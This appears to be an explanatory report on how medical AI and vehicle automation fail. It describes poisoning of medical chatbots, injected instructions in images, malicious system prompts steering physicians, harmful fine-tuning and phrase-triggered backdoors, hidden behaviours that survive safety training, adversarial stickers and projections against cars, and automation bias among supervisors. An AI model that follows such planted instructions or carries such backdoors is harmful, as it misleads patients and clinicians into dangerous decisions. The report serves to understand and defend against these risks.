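Patients' own chatbots read the open web, so an attacker can plant false information there without access to anyone's records. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented "bixonimania", a skin condition supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing the eyes. Citing a report in *Nature*, Tangermann writes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the team uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, a site for papers not yet peer reviewed. The papers contained obvious signs that they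 were fake. Gavi notes in *The fake disease that fooled the internet* that the team made up the authors and their institutions, and credited the funding to the "University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad".

In 2025, a popular chatbot might have told someone who described sore, itchy eyes that they had bixonimania, a disease a researcher had invented to test AI, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The hoax also fooled people. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the fake papers as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their article.

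Someone could try to promote a dangerous remedy in the same way. It would probably be harder, because a chatbot looking up bixonimania could find only the hoax, whereas a false claim about insulin would compete with thousands of accurate pages. Rare diseases and new drugs seem more likely targets, because there is little published about them to contradict a forgery.

Images can also carry attacks. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues warned in *Science* that changes to a medical image too small for a person to notice could make an AI system change its diagnosis, and that billing fraud gave people a motive to make them. Most systems then did one job, such as classifying moles. Later models can read text as well as images, which lets attackers put instructions in an image. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment by Clusmann and colleagues in which such instructions made models significantly worse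 at detecting malignant lesions.

### People who control the model

An insider who can edit a system's standing instructions can make it harmful without tricking it. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested how such a person could influence doctors' decisions. In the study, 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care (the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions), used an AI assistant to make decisions about anonymised cases from that field. Without knowing it, each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, one telling it to steer them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones.

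Physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time with the helpful assistant and 49% of the time with the malicious one. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%, and more experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. With the malicious assistant, 190 physicians made at least one harmful decision, and 141 of them reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering, so the experiment gives hospitals little support for relying on doctors to notice sabotage. The effect could be smaller in practice, because no patient's life depended on these decisions and a nurse or pharmacist on a real ward might object.

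An insider could also retrain the model. Hospitals and their suppliers often adapt a general model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, compared malicious fine-tuning with giving the model malicious instructions. They used real patients' notes and tried to make the model discourage vaccination, recommend dangerous drug combinations and order unnecessary tests.

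| Share of responses | Before the attack | With malicious instructions | After fine-tuning on harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o recommends vaccination | 88.1% | 6.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o recommends a dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o recommends an MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B recommends vaccination | 99.5% | 2.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.3 70B recommends a dangerous drug combination | 3.0% | 86.0% | 94.5% |
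| Llama-3.3 70B recommends an MRI scan | 36.0% | 95.5% | 98.0% |

Fine-tuning on good examples had no such effect, so the harmful examples caused these changes. Someone could plausibly use the unnecessary tests for fraud, since a clinic that owns a scanner would profit from more scans. Patients would face false alarms and, with CT scans and X-rays, extra radiation. The models in the study are now old, but the newer ones among them were no more resistant, and Llama-3.3 was easier to corrupt than the Llama-2 models.

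Harmful fine-tuning is harder to detect than malicious instructions, which are easy to find if someone reads them. On MedQA's exam questions, GPT-4o scored 80.2% after training on dangerous drug combinations and 80.8% after training on good examples. Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack barely changes scores on such benchmarks. However, on PubMedQA, a test based on research papers, the harmful training lowered the score from 67.7% to 61.2%, more than chance would easily explain. A hospital would miss even this drop unless it had a clean version of the model for comparison.

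Corrupting Llama-3.3 left a trace in the weights that fine-tuning added to the model, which were larger when more of the training examples were harmful. Most customers of a commercial chatbot cannot check for this because they do not have access to the weights.

The attacker may never have worked for the hospital. Many healthcare organisations run open models on their own computers because of privacy rules, and anyone can download such a model, alter it and publish the altered copy. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) found that false medical facts inserted directly into a model spread to its answers on related questions. Further training may not remove the problem, as Goh and colleagues cite research from Anthropic in which hidden behaviours survived standard safety training.

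### Poisoned training data

An attacker with no access to any model can publish false text and wait for developers to collect it. Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) simulated this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, using the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. NYU Langone, the research team's hospital system, gives the example of a fake study claiming that surgeons can safely open a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

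*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. In a collection of 100 billion words, that is a million words, or about ten novels, which a language model could write cheaply. NYU Langone also mentions GPT-4 and Llama 2 as targets, but the team simulated its attack on the Pile, so the result doesn't show that anyone has corrupted either product.

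Yang and colleagues needed a far larger share of harmful examples, and for some tests the effect kept growing until these examples made up about three-quarters of the fine-tuning data. The two findings are compatible because Alber and colleagues measured a modest rise in harmful answers, whereas Yang and colleagues reversed a model's usual advice. An attacker can also target only prompts that contain a particular phrase. In an experiment by Wan and colleagues that Goh and colleagues describe, 100 poisoned examples were enough to bias a model's output whenever such a phrase appeared. Tests that don't include the phrase would miss the bias.

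Poisoning training data is poorly suited to harming a particular person. The attacker can't control which developers collect his text or whether their filters remove it, and he may wait a year or more for a model trained on it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that planted instructions are often the more pressing danger for systems that look up documents or carry out tasks. This seems right, since planted instructions can work as soon as a system reads them. Poisoned data is more worrying as propaganda, because someone who wants fewer people to be vaccinated doesn't need to reach particular patients.

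### Why are documented injuries scarce?

These attacks were simulations, security tests and a hoax about a harmless disease, and none of them injured a patient. Few injuries from attacks on medical AI have been documented, although the attacks often succeed more than 80% of the time in the laboratory.

A laboratory success rate applies only once the attacker has access. Suppose, using invented numbers, that malicious software alters one health conversation in a million, 94% of the altered conversations produce unsafe advice, 1 patient in 20 is able and willing to follow that advice, and 1 in 5 of those who follow it is harmed. That makes about one injury in 106 million conversations. But at 40 million conversations a day, roughly the number of medical questions ChatGPT receives, there would be nearly 140 injuries a year. For nobody to hear of these injuries, attacks would have to be rarer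 than this or go unrecognised.

Covert attacks could easily go unrecognised because their results look like ordinary chatbot mistakes. Most of the physicians misled by Barrit and colleagues' assistant noticed nothing odd, and patients would probably notice even less because they know less medicine. The chatbot company may have a record of the altered message, but nobody has a reason to look for it unless the patient complains.

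Attackers may also have little to gain. A criminal who controls a woman's phone gains more by stealing her money than by giving her bad medical advice. Someone who wants to kill a relative has more reliable methods than getting a chatbot to mislead the victim. Drug seekers gain nothing from a chatbot that can't prescribe, though that will change if prescribing services like Utah's extend to drugs that people misuse.

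Sellers have a clearer motive, but they can also influence recommendations openly by buying advertisements. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. A drug company that can get this effect legally has little reason to hack anyone's browser. The maker of a worthless cancer remedy has more reason to do so, because a platform might refuse its advertisements.

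Deliberate injuries to particular patients are probably rare mainly because attackers have little incentive to cause them. This explanation is less convincing for hidden promotion, where the attacker wants sales and the injury is incidental. Weak reporting could conceal many of those cases. Chatbot companies could test this by asking patients whose conversations led to serious medical complaints whether they wrote everything in the messages the company received.

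## Why do the drivers and clinicians who should supervise AI stop checking it?

Many safety-critical AI systems depend on a person to catch their mistakes. Doctors are supposed to review a suggested diagnosis before acting on it, and drivers using driver assistance are supposed to watch the road and correct the car. Most of the physicians misled by Barrit and colleagues' sabotaged assistant noticed nothing odd, but supervisors also miss ordinary errors that nobody is trying to hide. Some supervisors are careless, but conscientious people also stop checking, for reasons that psychologists identified decades ago by studying pilots and industrial plant operators.

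### What supervision demands

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to check that the machine does it properly. That person must also handle whatever the designers could not automate, which is often the hardest part of the job.

People are bad at watching for rare failures. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. A driver on a quiet motorway may be in this position for hours. A radiologist who reads screening mammograms also looks mostly at normal images, since fewer than 1 in 100 of the women screened have cancer.

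Trust grows with each uneventful use. Suppose a commuter starts with no idea how often her car's driver assistance fails. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a failure on her next trip at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* trips without one. After 10 good trips that is 1 in 12, and after 500 it is about 1 in 500. Her growing confidence is reasonable, but it is based on the roads she usually drives, where she may never have encountered a fire engine parked across a closed lane. She may also have glanced at her phone on most of those trips without harm and learned that looking away is safe. This second lesson is more dangerous because she learned it on trips when the car needed no help.

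When the car does need help, the driver has to take over late. Bainbridge noted that plant operators need time to work out what the process is doing before they can make good decisions. A driver who looks up from a phone has to find the hazard, realise that the car isn't responding to it, and choose between braking and steering. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second, so if this takes three seconds, she travels more than 90 metres before she brakes or steers.

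Skills also fade without practice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they had the AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

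Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training its operators, because they so rarely get to practise. For the same reason, better software can make a supervised system more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver-assistance system makes one mistake every 1,000 miles that would cause a crash if nobody corrected it, and that an alert driver corrects 999 of every 1,000 mistakes. That makes one crash per million miles. The maker then improves the software so that it makes such a mistake only once every 10,000 miles. If the driver, who now hardly ever sees a mistake, corrects only 98 in 100, there is a crash every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before.

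The improvement makes the driver safer only if she still corrects more than 99 in 100 mistakes. If the software eventually makes only one such mistake in 10 million miles, even a driver who sleeps the whole way will be safer than the alert driver was at the start. The danger is greatest between these two stages, when mistakes are rare enough that the driver stops paying attention but still common enough that she needs to catch them.

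### Misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) describes three problems in how people use automation. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, so that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would help. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without considering how this will affect the people who work with it.

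ISO's "reasonably foreseeable misuse" means use outside the intended purpose. In Parasuraman and Riley's sense, however, a driver who watches a film while using motorway assistance is misusing it even on a motorway. American regulators use the word for both kinds of behaviour.

In experiments that Parasuraman and Riley discuss, people flew a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and checked an automatic system that monitored the engines. They missed more of that system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. People whose only task was to check the system noticed its failures easily. So people seem to over-rely on automation partly because they shift their attention from whatever appears to be working to the tasks that need them. This makes over-reliance a particular risk for a doctor with a full waiting room.

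False alarms are a common reason people stop heeding automated warnings. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 prescriptions in a hospital are dangerous, and the prescribing software flags 19 of them. It also flags 10% of the 9,980 safe ones, so there are 998 false alarms and fewer than 1 alert in 50 is genuine. A doctor who dismisses every alert will be right about 98% of the time, but will let through all 19 dangerous prescriptions that the software caught. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug alerts. Those systems followed fixed rules, but an AI system that raises too many alarms would encourage the same habit.

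### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Researchers measure over-reliance by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

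In the same year, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, an experiment with 457 American hospital clinicians. The participants judged the causes of breathing failure in written cases, some with advice from an ordinary model and some with advice from one the researchers had deliberately biased. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. The researchers also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, hoping that clinicians would spot bad reasoning, but this did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

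Both experiments used systems that classify images or cases, and a language model might be more persuasive because it gives reasons in fluent prose. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received recommendations without errors, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

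| Participants | Accuracy in the comparison condition | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 79.7%, correct advice | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 81.3%, correct advice | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 82.3%, correct advice | 45.5% |
| Hospital clinicians (Jabbour and colleagues) | 73.0%, no advice | about 62% |
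| Physicians trained in AI (Qazi and colleagues) | 84.9%, correct advice | 73.3%, wrong in half the cases |
| Neurocritical care physicians (Barrit and colleagues, 2026) | 83%, helpful assistant | 25% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Qazi and colleagues averaged over all six cases and found a difference of 14.0 points between the groups after statistical adjustment. If the wrong advice did no harm in the three cases with sound recommendations, the loss in the three cases with wrong advice was about 28 points. Barrit and colleagues' assistant argued for harmful decisions throughout a conversation, which is probably harder to resist than a single wrong suggestion.

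Experience partly protected the mammography readers, but even the most experienced got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. It did not clearly protect the physicians in Barrit and colleagues' study. Training did not prevent the errors in Pakistan, and we can't tell whether it reduced them because there was no untrained group for comparison.

All four studies used many more wrong suggestions than a hospital would accept from a product. They may therefore underestimate over-reliance at work, because people who see an error every few cases have good reason to become suspicious. On the other hand, participants may have checked less carefully because no patient would suffer from a mistake. The studies show that wrong advice can mislead competent clinicians, but they do not measure how many patients it harms.

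### Clinicians who ignore right advice

The opposite error, relying on AI too little, gets less attention because it looks like normal practice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a Stanford team led by Ethan Goh (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

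Physicians may have seen the right answer and rejected it, which would be disuse. But many probably never got GPT-4's best answer, because they used it like a search engine, whereas the researchers gave it the whole case with a carefully written prompt. Both happened in the Oxford trial. The result also depends on the task. In a later trial by members of the same team, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians decided how to manage patients, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it.

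*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), provides better evidence of disuse. In an experiment, professional radiologists gave probabilities for their diagnoses, so the researchers could work out how much each probability should have changed after the radiologist saw the AI's prediction. On average, the radiologists gave the prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. AI assistance did not improve their diagnoses overall.

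Clinicians follow AI too much in some experiments and too little in others, so general advice to be more sceptical would reduce the first problem but worsen the second. Suppose a doctor is right in 75% of cases, an AI system is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. If she could tell which of them was right whenever they disagreed, she would be right in 97.5% of cases, because both are wrong in only 2.5%. Telling her to trust the system less would move her from the 90% she would reach by always following it towards the 75% she reaches alone. It would help more to give clinicians a way to recognise the cases in which the system is wrong, because the participants in these experiments were poor at that.

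### What happened with Autopilot

Drivers have less time than doctors to decide whether to intervene, and their cars record their mistakes. The largest official study of such records is an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla designed Autosteer mainly for motorways and similar roads.

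The investigation began in August 2021 with eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA22002) in June 2022. An early review covered 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. Collision warnings activated before most of these crashes, and automatic braking before about half. NHTSA found that Autopilot disengaged, on average, less than one second before impact. At 70 mph, a driver who waited for Autopilot to disengage before taking over would have had less than 31 metres to respond.

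NHTSA investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and considered 467 of them relevant, according to *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the case. The breakdown comes from a companion NHTSA document, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| Result of the review | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant: the front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
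| Relevant: the Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Relevant: the driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Set aside: the car was using Full Self-Driving Beta | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other reasons | 37 | 0 |

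NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver played an apparent role. Those 13 crashes killed 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. A car at 70 mph travels about 156 metres in five seconds, and Britain's Highway Code gives a stopping distance of 96 metres from that speed. Yet in 82% of 135 incidents with suitable data, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. In one case, a Tesla at highway speed hit a child who was getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the child in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

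These drivers had satisfied the car's checks on their attention, so before the recall the checks could pass a driver who was not watching the road. NHTSA concluded that the system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for how much of the driving Autopilot could do, and that the gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

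Some features of Autopilot's design discouraged drivers from staying involved. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. In the other makers' systems that NHTSA tested, lane-keeping yielded to the driver and then resumed by itself. A Tesla driver could also turn the wheel enough to cancel Autosteer without noticing that it was off, while cruise control maintained the car's speed. Psychologists call this kind of false belief about what a machine is currently doing mode confusion. Investigators studied 55 crashes in which this happened in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver isn't in control. Other makers prefer words such as "assist".

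In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the drivers misused the automation and the maker abused it. NHTSA's evidence against the maker is a mostly qualitative comparison with other makers. The timing of the braking is weaker evidence than it seems, because drivers without assistance also hit things they had plenty of time to see. To show how much inattention Autopilot added, investigators would have needed the same measurements from ordinary crashes.

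### The recall and whether it worked

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all of its cars on American roads. Tesla accepted in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that the controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. It also said that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting voluntarily to resolve the investigation. Tesla maintains that the driver is the operator and remains responsible at all times, with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road.

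The recall was a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

- an optional way of starting Autopilot with a single pull of the lever, which makes an accidental steering override switch off the cruise control too, so that the car slows noticeably
- stricter demands on attention when the car approaches traffic lights or stop signs away from motorways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
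- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore its warnings
- larger and higher warnings on the screens of two models

In April 2024, NHTSA closed the first investigation and, on the same day, opened another into whether this remedy was adequate. It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, nine of them frontal, six from loss of grip and five after an accidental override. In one preliminary test, its engineers found no difference between updated and older software in when the warnings started. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA also objects that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. That part was the single pull, which was meant to prevent mode confusion. Drivers who don't know they are at risk of mode confusion have little reason to look for the setting.

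The 20 crashes between mid-December and late April amount to between four and five a month, compared with roughly 17 a month between August 2022 and the end of August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types. But the update reached cars gradually, reports arrive late, and the count of 20 was preliminary, so these figures don't show whether the update worked. A fair test would compare crashes per mile in cars with and without the update, and NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage divided that way.

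NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, almost 99%, by January 2026. Digital Trends (2026) points out that such a figure doesn't show whether the fix worked.

### Is Autopilot safer anyway?

Tesla argued at the time of the recall that its customers were far safer with Autopilot available. EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further* quotes Tesla's figures for the last quarter of 2022, which were one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 1.4 million miles in Teslas driven without it. If the comparison were fair, driving with Autopilot would have been more than three times as safe.

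The roads are different, however. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are no junctions or pedestrians and crashes per mile are rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Autopilot makes no difference at all, and that Teslas crash once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every million miles elsewhere. If 95% of Autopilot miles and 20% of other miles are on motorways, the crash rates per million miles are

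0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.29 with Autopilot, and

0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 1 = 0.85 without it.

Autopilot would then seem about three times as safe even if it hadn't prevented a single crash. Drivers may also take over in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, so the most dangerous miles count as manual driving. Even a fair comparison would measure the car and its driver together, so it couldn't show whether the driver was still supervising.

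Crash counts are also incomplete. Tesla usually receives automatic notice of a crash only if an airbag or similar device goes off, and NHTSA notes that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. NHTSA also found crashes with Autopilot engaged that the cars had not reported to Tesla. These gaps can make Tesla's cars look safer than they are when compared with the national average. They matter less when Tesla compares its own cars with each other, because minor crashes are missing from both sides. Tesla can look worse than other makers, however, because most of them wait for customers to report a crash and so hear of fewer. NHTSA therefore didn't base its findings on a simple comparison of crash rates.

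Tesla's claim and NHTSA's finding could both be true. A system might prevent many small lapses, such as drifting out of a lane, while encouraging long periods of inattention that occasionally kill someone. A regulator can reasonably ask the maker to prevent those deaths even if the system does more good than harm.

### Full Self-Driving

The more capable of Tesla's two systems is now Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. Despite its name, it is only a driver-assistance system. Findings about Autopilot don't automatically apply to FSD, but Bainbridge's ironies apply more strongly because FSD gives drivers even less to do.

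In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded an investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles according to Digital Trends. The investigation concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which glare, dust or something else in the air obscured the cameras' view. FSD is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to recognise the conditions or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA thinks it may not know of every such crash, because limits in Tesla's data made them hard to identify.

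These cases suggest that even an attentive driver may not always know when to step in, because he needs to know when the system is impaired as well as what the road looks like. He can see fog or low sun, but he can't see how much they affect the cameras. If the car carries on smoothly, he may reasonably assume that it still detects the vehicle ahead. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, suggests that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene.

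NHTSA has also been investigating FSD since October 2025 because of more than 50 reports of traffic violations. On 10 September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, urged the US transport secretary to act on drivers who don't supervise at all. CNA reports that his letter cited 43 videos collected by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. He also asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's driver monitoring in conditions that prevent it from working.

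Those 43 videos are weak evidence of how often drivers fall asleep, because some may be staged and nobody knows how many miles of driving they represent. But if even a few are genuine, the monitoring doesn't always wake a sleeping driver or stop the car in time. Some drivers also deliberately defeat the monitors, which puts them on the border between benign and adversarial users.

Tesla says that both of its systems require "fully attentive" drivers. But when its chief executive, Elon Musk, was asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he replied, according to Digital Trends, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every American state. Drivers who hear Musk's answer have some excuse for thinking that the on-screen warnings are a formality.

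### Fairfield and Katy

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove at motorway speed into a closed section of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, where police were investigating an earlier fatal crash. Flares and cones marked the closure. The car hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* reports that the 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on.

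If he was right, FSD did not stop for a marked closure full of flashing lights, and the monitoring did not get a sleeping driver to take over. The crash would also closely resemble those that led NHTSA to open its first investigation five years earlier. But Digital Trends notes that investigators have not independently confirmed that FSD was active at the moment of impact, and Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026) adds that the California Highway Patrol did not say whether the system had been engaged throughout. The police have not released the car's model or software version either.

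A crash four months earlier shows why these details matter. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reported that the driver told the sheriff's office he was using the car's automated driving technology. Many readers would have concluded that he trusted the car and it failed.

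The data from the car pointed to a different cause. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), confirms that the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. Tesla had already given much the same account. Its head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the driver kept the pedal down even after the impact, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026).

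Fortune (2026) took the finding to suggest that the software was not to blame. That is the natural reading, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the driver pressed the pedal. On the evidence so far, the crash in Katy isn't an example of over-reliance, because the driver had taken control of the car's speed from the system.

The Katy crash is also one of 46 Tesla crashes that NHTSA has selected for special investigation over the past decade because of suspected or reported use of driver assistance. Counting all 46 as software failures, or all as cases of driver inattention, would misclassify the Katy crash. For the Fairfield crash, the car's data could show whether FSD was steering, whether it warned the driver, and whether he touched the controls.

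## How do hostile people interfere with automated vehicles?

The drivers in Fairfield and Katy were inside their cars, but strangers outside can also make an automated vehicle behave dangerously. They can deceive its sensors, or block and damage it. Customers can also abuse robotaxi services. None of this requires hacking the car's software, which is the main concern of automotive security standards. Researchers have mainly studied deception, although the trouble robotaxis have on the street comes mostly from people who stand in their way.

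### Why stickers can change what a car sees

A classifier is a program that sorts images into categories such as "stop sign" and "speed limit". It computes a score for each category from the brightness of every pixel and picks the highest. In the simplest kind, the score is a weighted sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image has 10,000 pixels, that each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that brightness runs from 0 to 1. An attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and darkens the others by the same amount. The score rises by

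10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2,

which may be enough to put the wrong category ahead, although a person would hardly see the difference. If the same small changes went in random directions, most would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.02. A classifier can therefore cope well with ordinary camera noise and still fail on a pattern that someone has calculated.

Modern classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they have a similar weakness. On the street, an attacker can't adjust individual pixels, and the camera's view changes with distance, angle and light. Physical attacks therefore use fewer, larger changes, such as stickers, in a pattern chosen to work across many views.

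In the best-known early example, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier misread the sign in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected that a car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole street scene, and that the best detectors still recognised the altered signs. Later attacks targeted detectors too, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car on the road.

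In 2020 Nassi and colleagues showed that an attacker can fool driver-assistance systems without touching a sign, by projecting flat images of pedestrians and road signs into the scene. The systems treated the images as real. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) reports that an image had to appear for only 0.42 seconds to affect a Tesla and 0.125 seconds to affect a system from Mobileye, a supplier to carmakers. The cars halted or displayed the wrong speed limit. Unlike a sticker, a projected image leaves no evidence. *Ghost Attack* (2026) attributes the problem to missing depth information, since a flat picture of a man can look the same to a camera as a real man. A car that also measures distance, for example with laser sensors, has a way to tell them apart. These results describe the systems of 2020, and carmakers have changed their software many times since.

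### Tests on cars that people can buy

In most of the early work, researchers attacked models that academics had built. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, tested three published attacks on four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. All three attacks use stickers to stop a car from recognising a sign. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the team designed the stickers using two publicly available models and hoped that the effect would carry over to the cars. They targeted stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, depending on which signs each car could recognise.

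This gave 30 combinations, each run three times. The attack failed every time in 28 of them and succeeded every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks carried over from one model to another. Both successful combinations were against the stop-sign function of the same car. The attack with the highest reported success rate in its original paper (89.8%) failed in every run.

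Wang and colleagues think that part of the reason is memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, and drove past the spot up to a minute later. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment of the approach, because one glimpse is enough for the car to remember it. To make the car see a sign that doesn't exist, it has to work only once. If the car has *n* independent chances to read the sign and the attack defeats each with probability *p*, then

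hiding a real sign succeeds with probability *p*^*n*, and

planting a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

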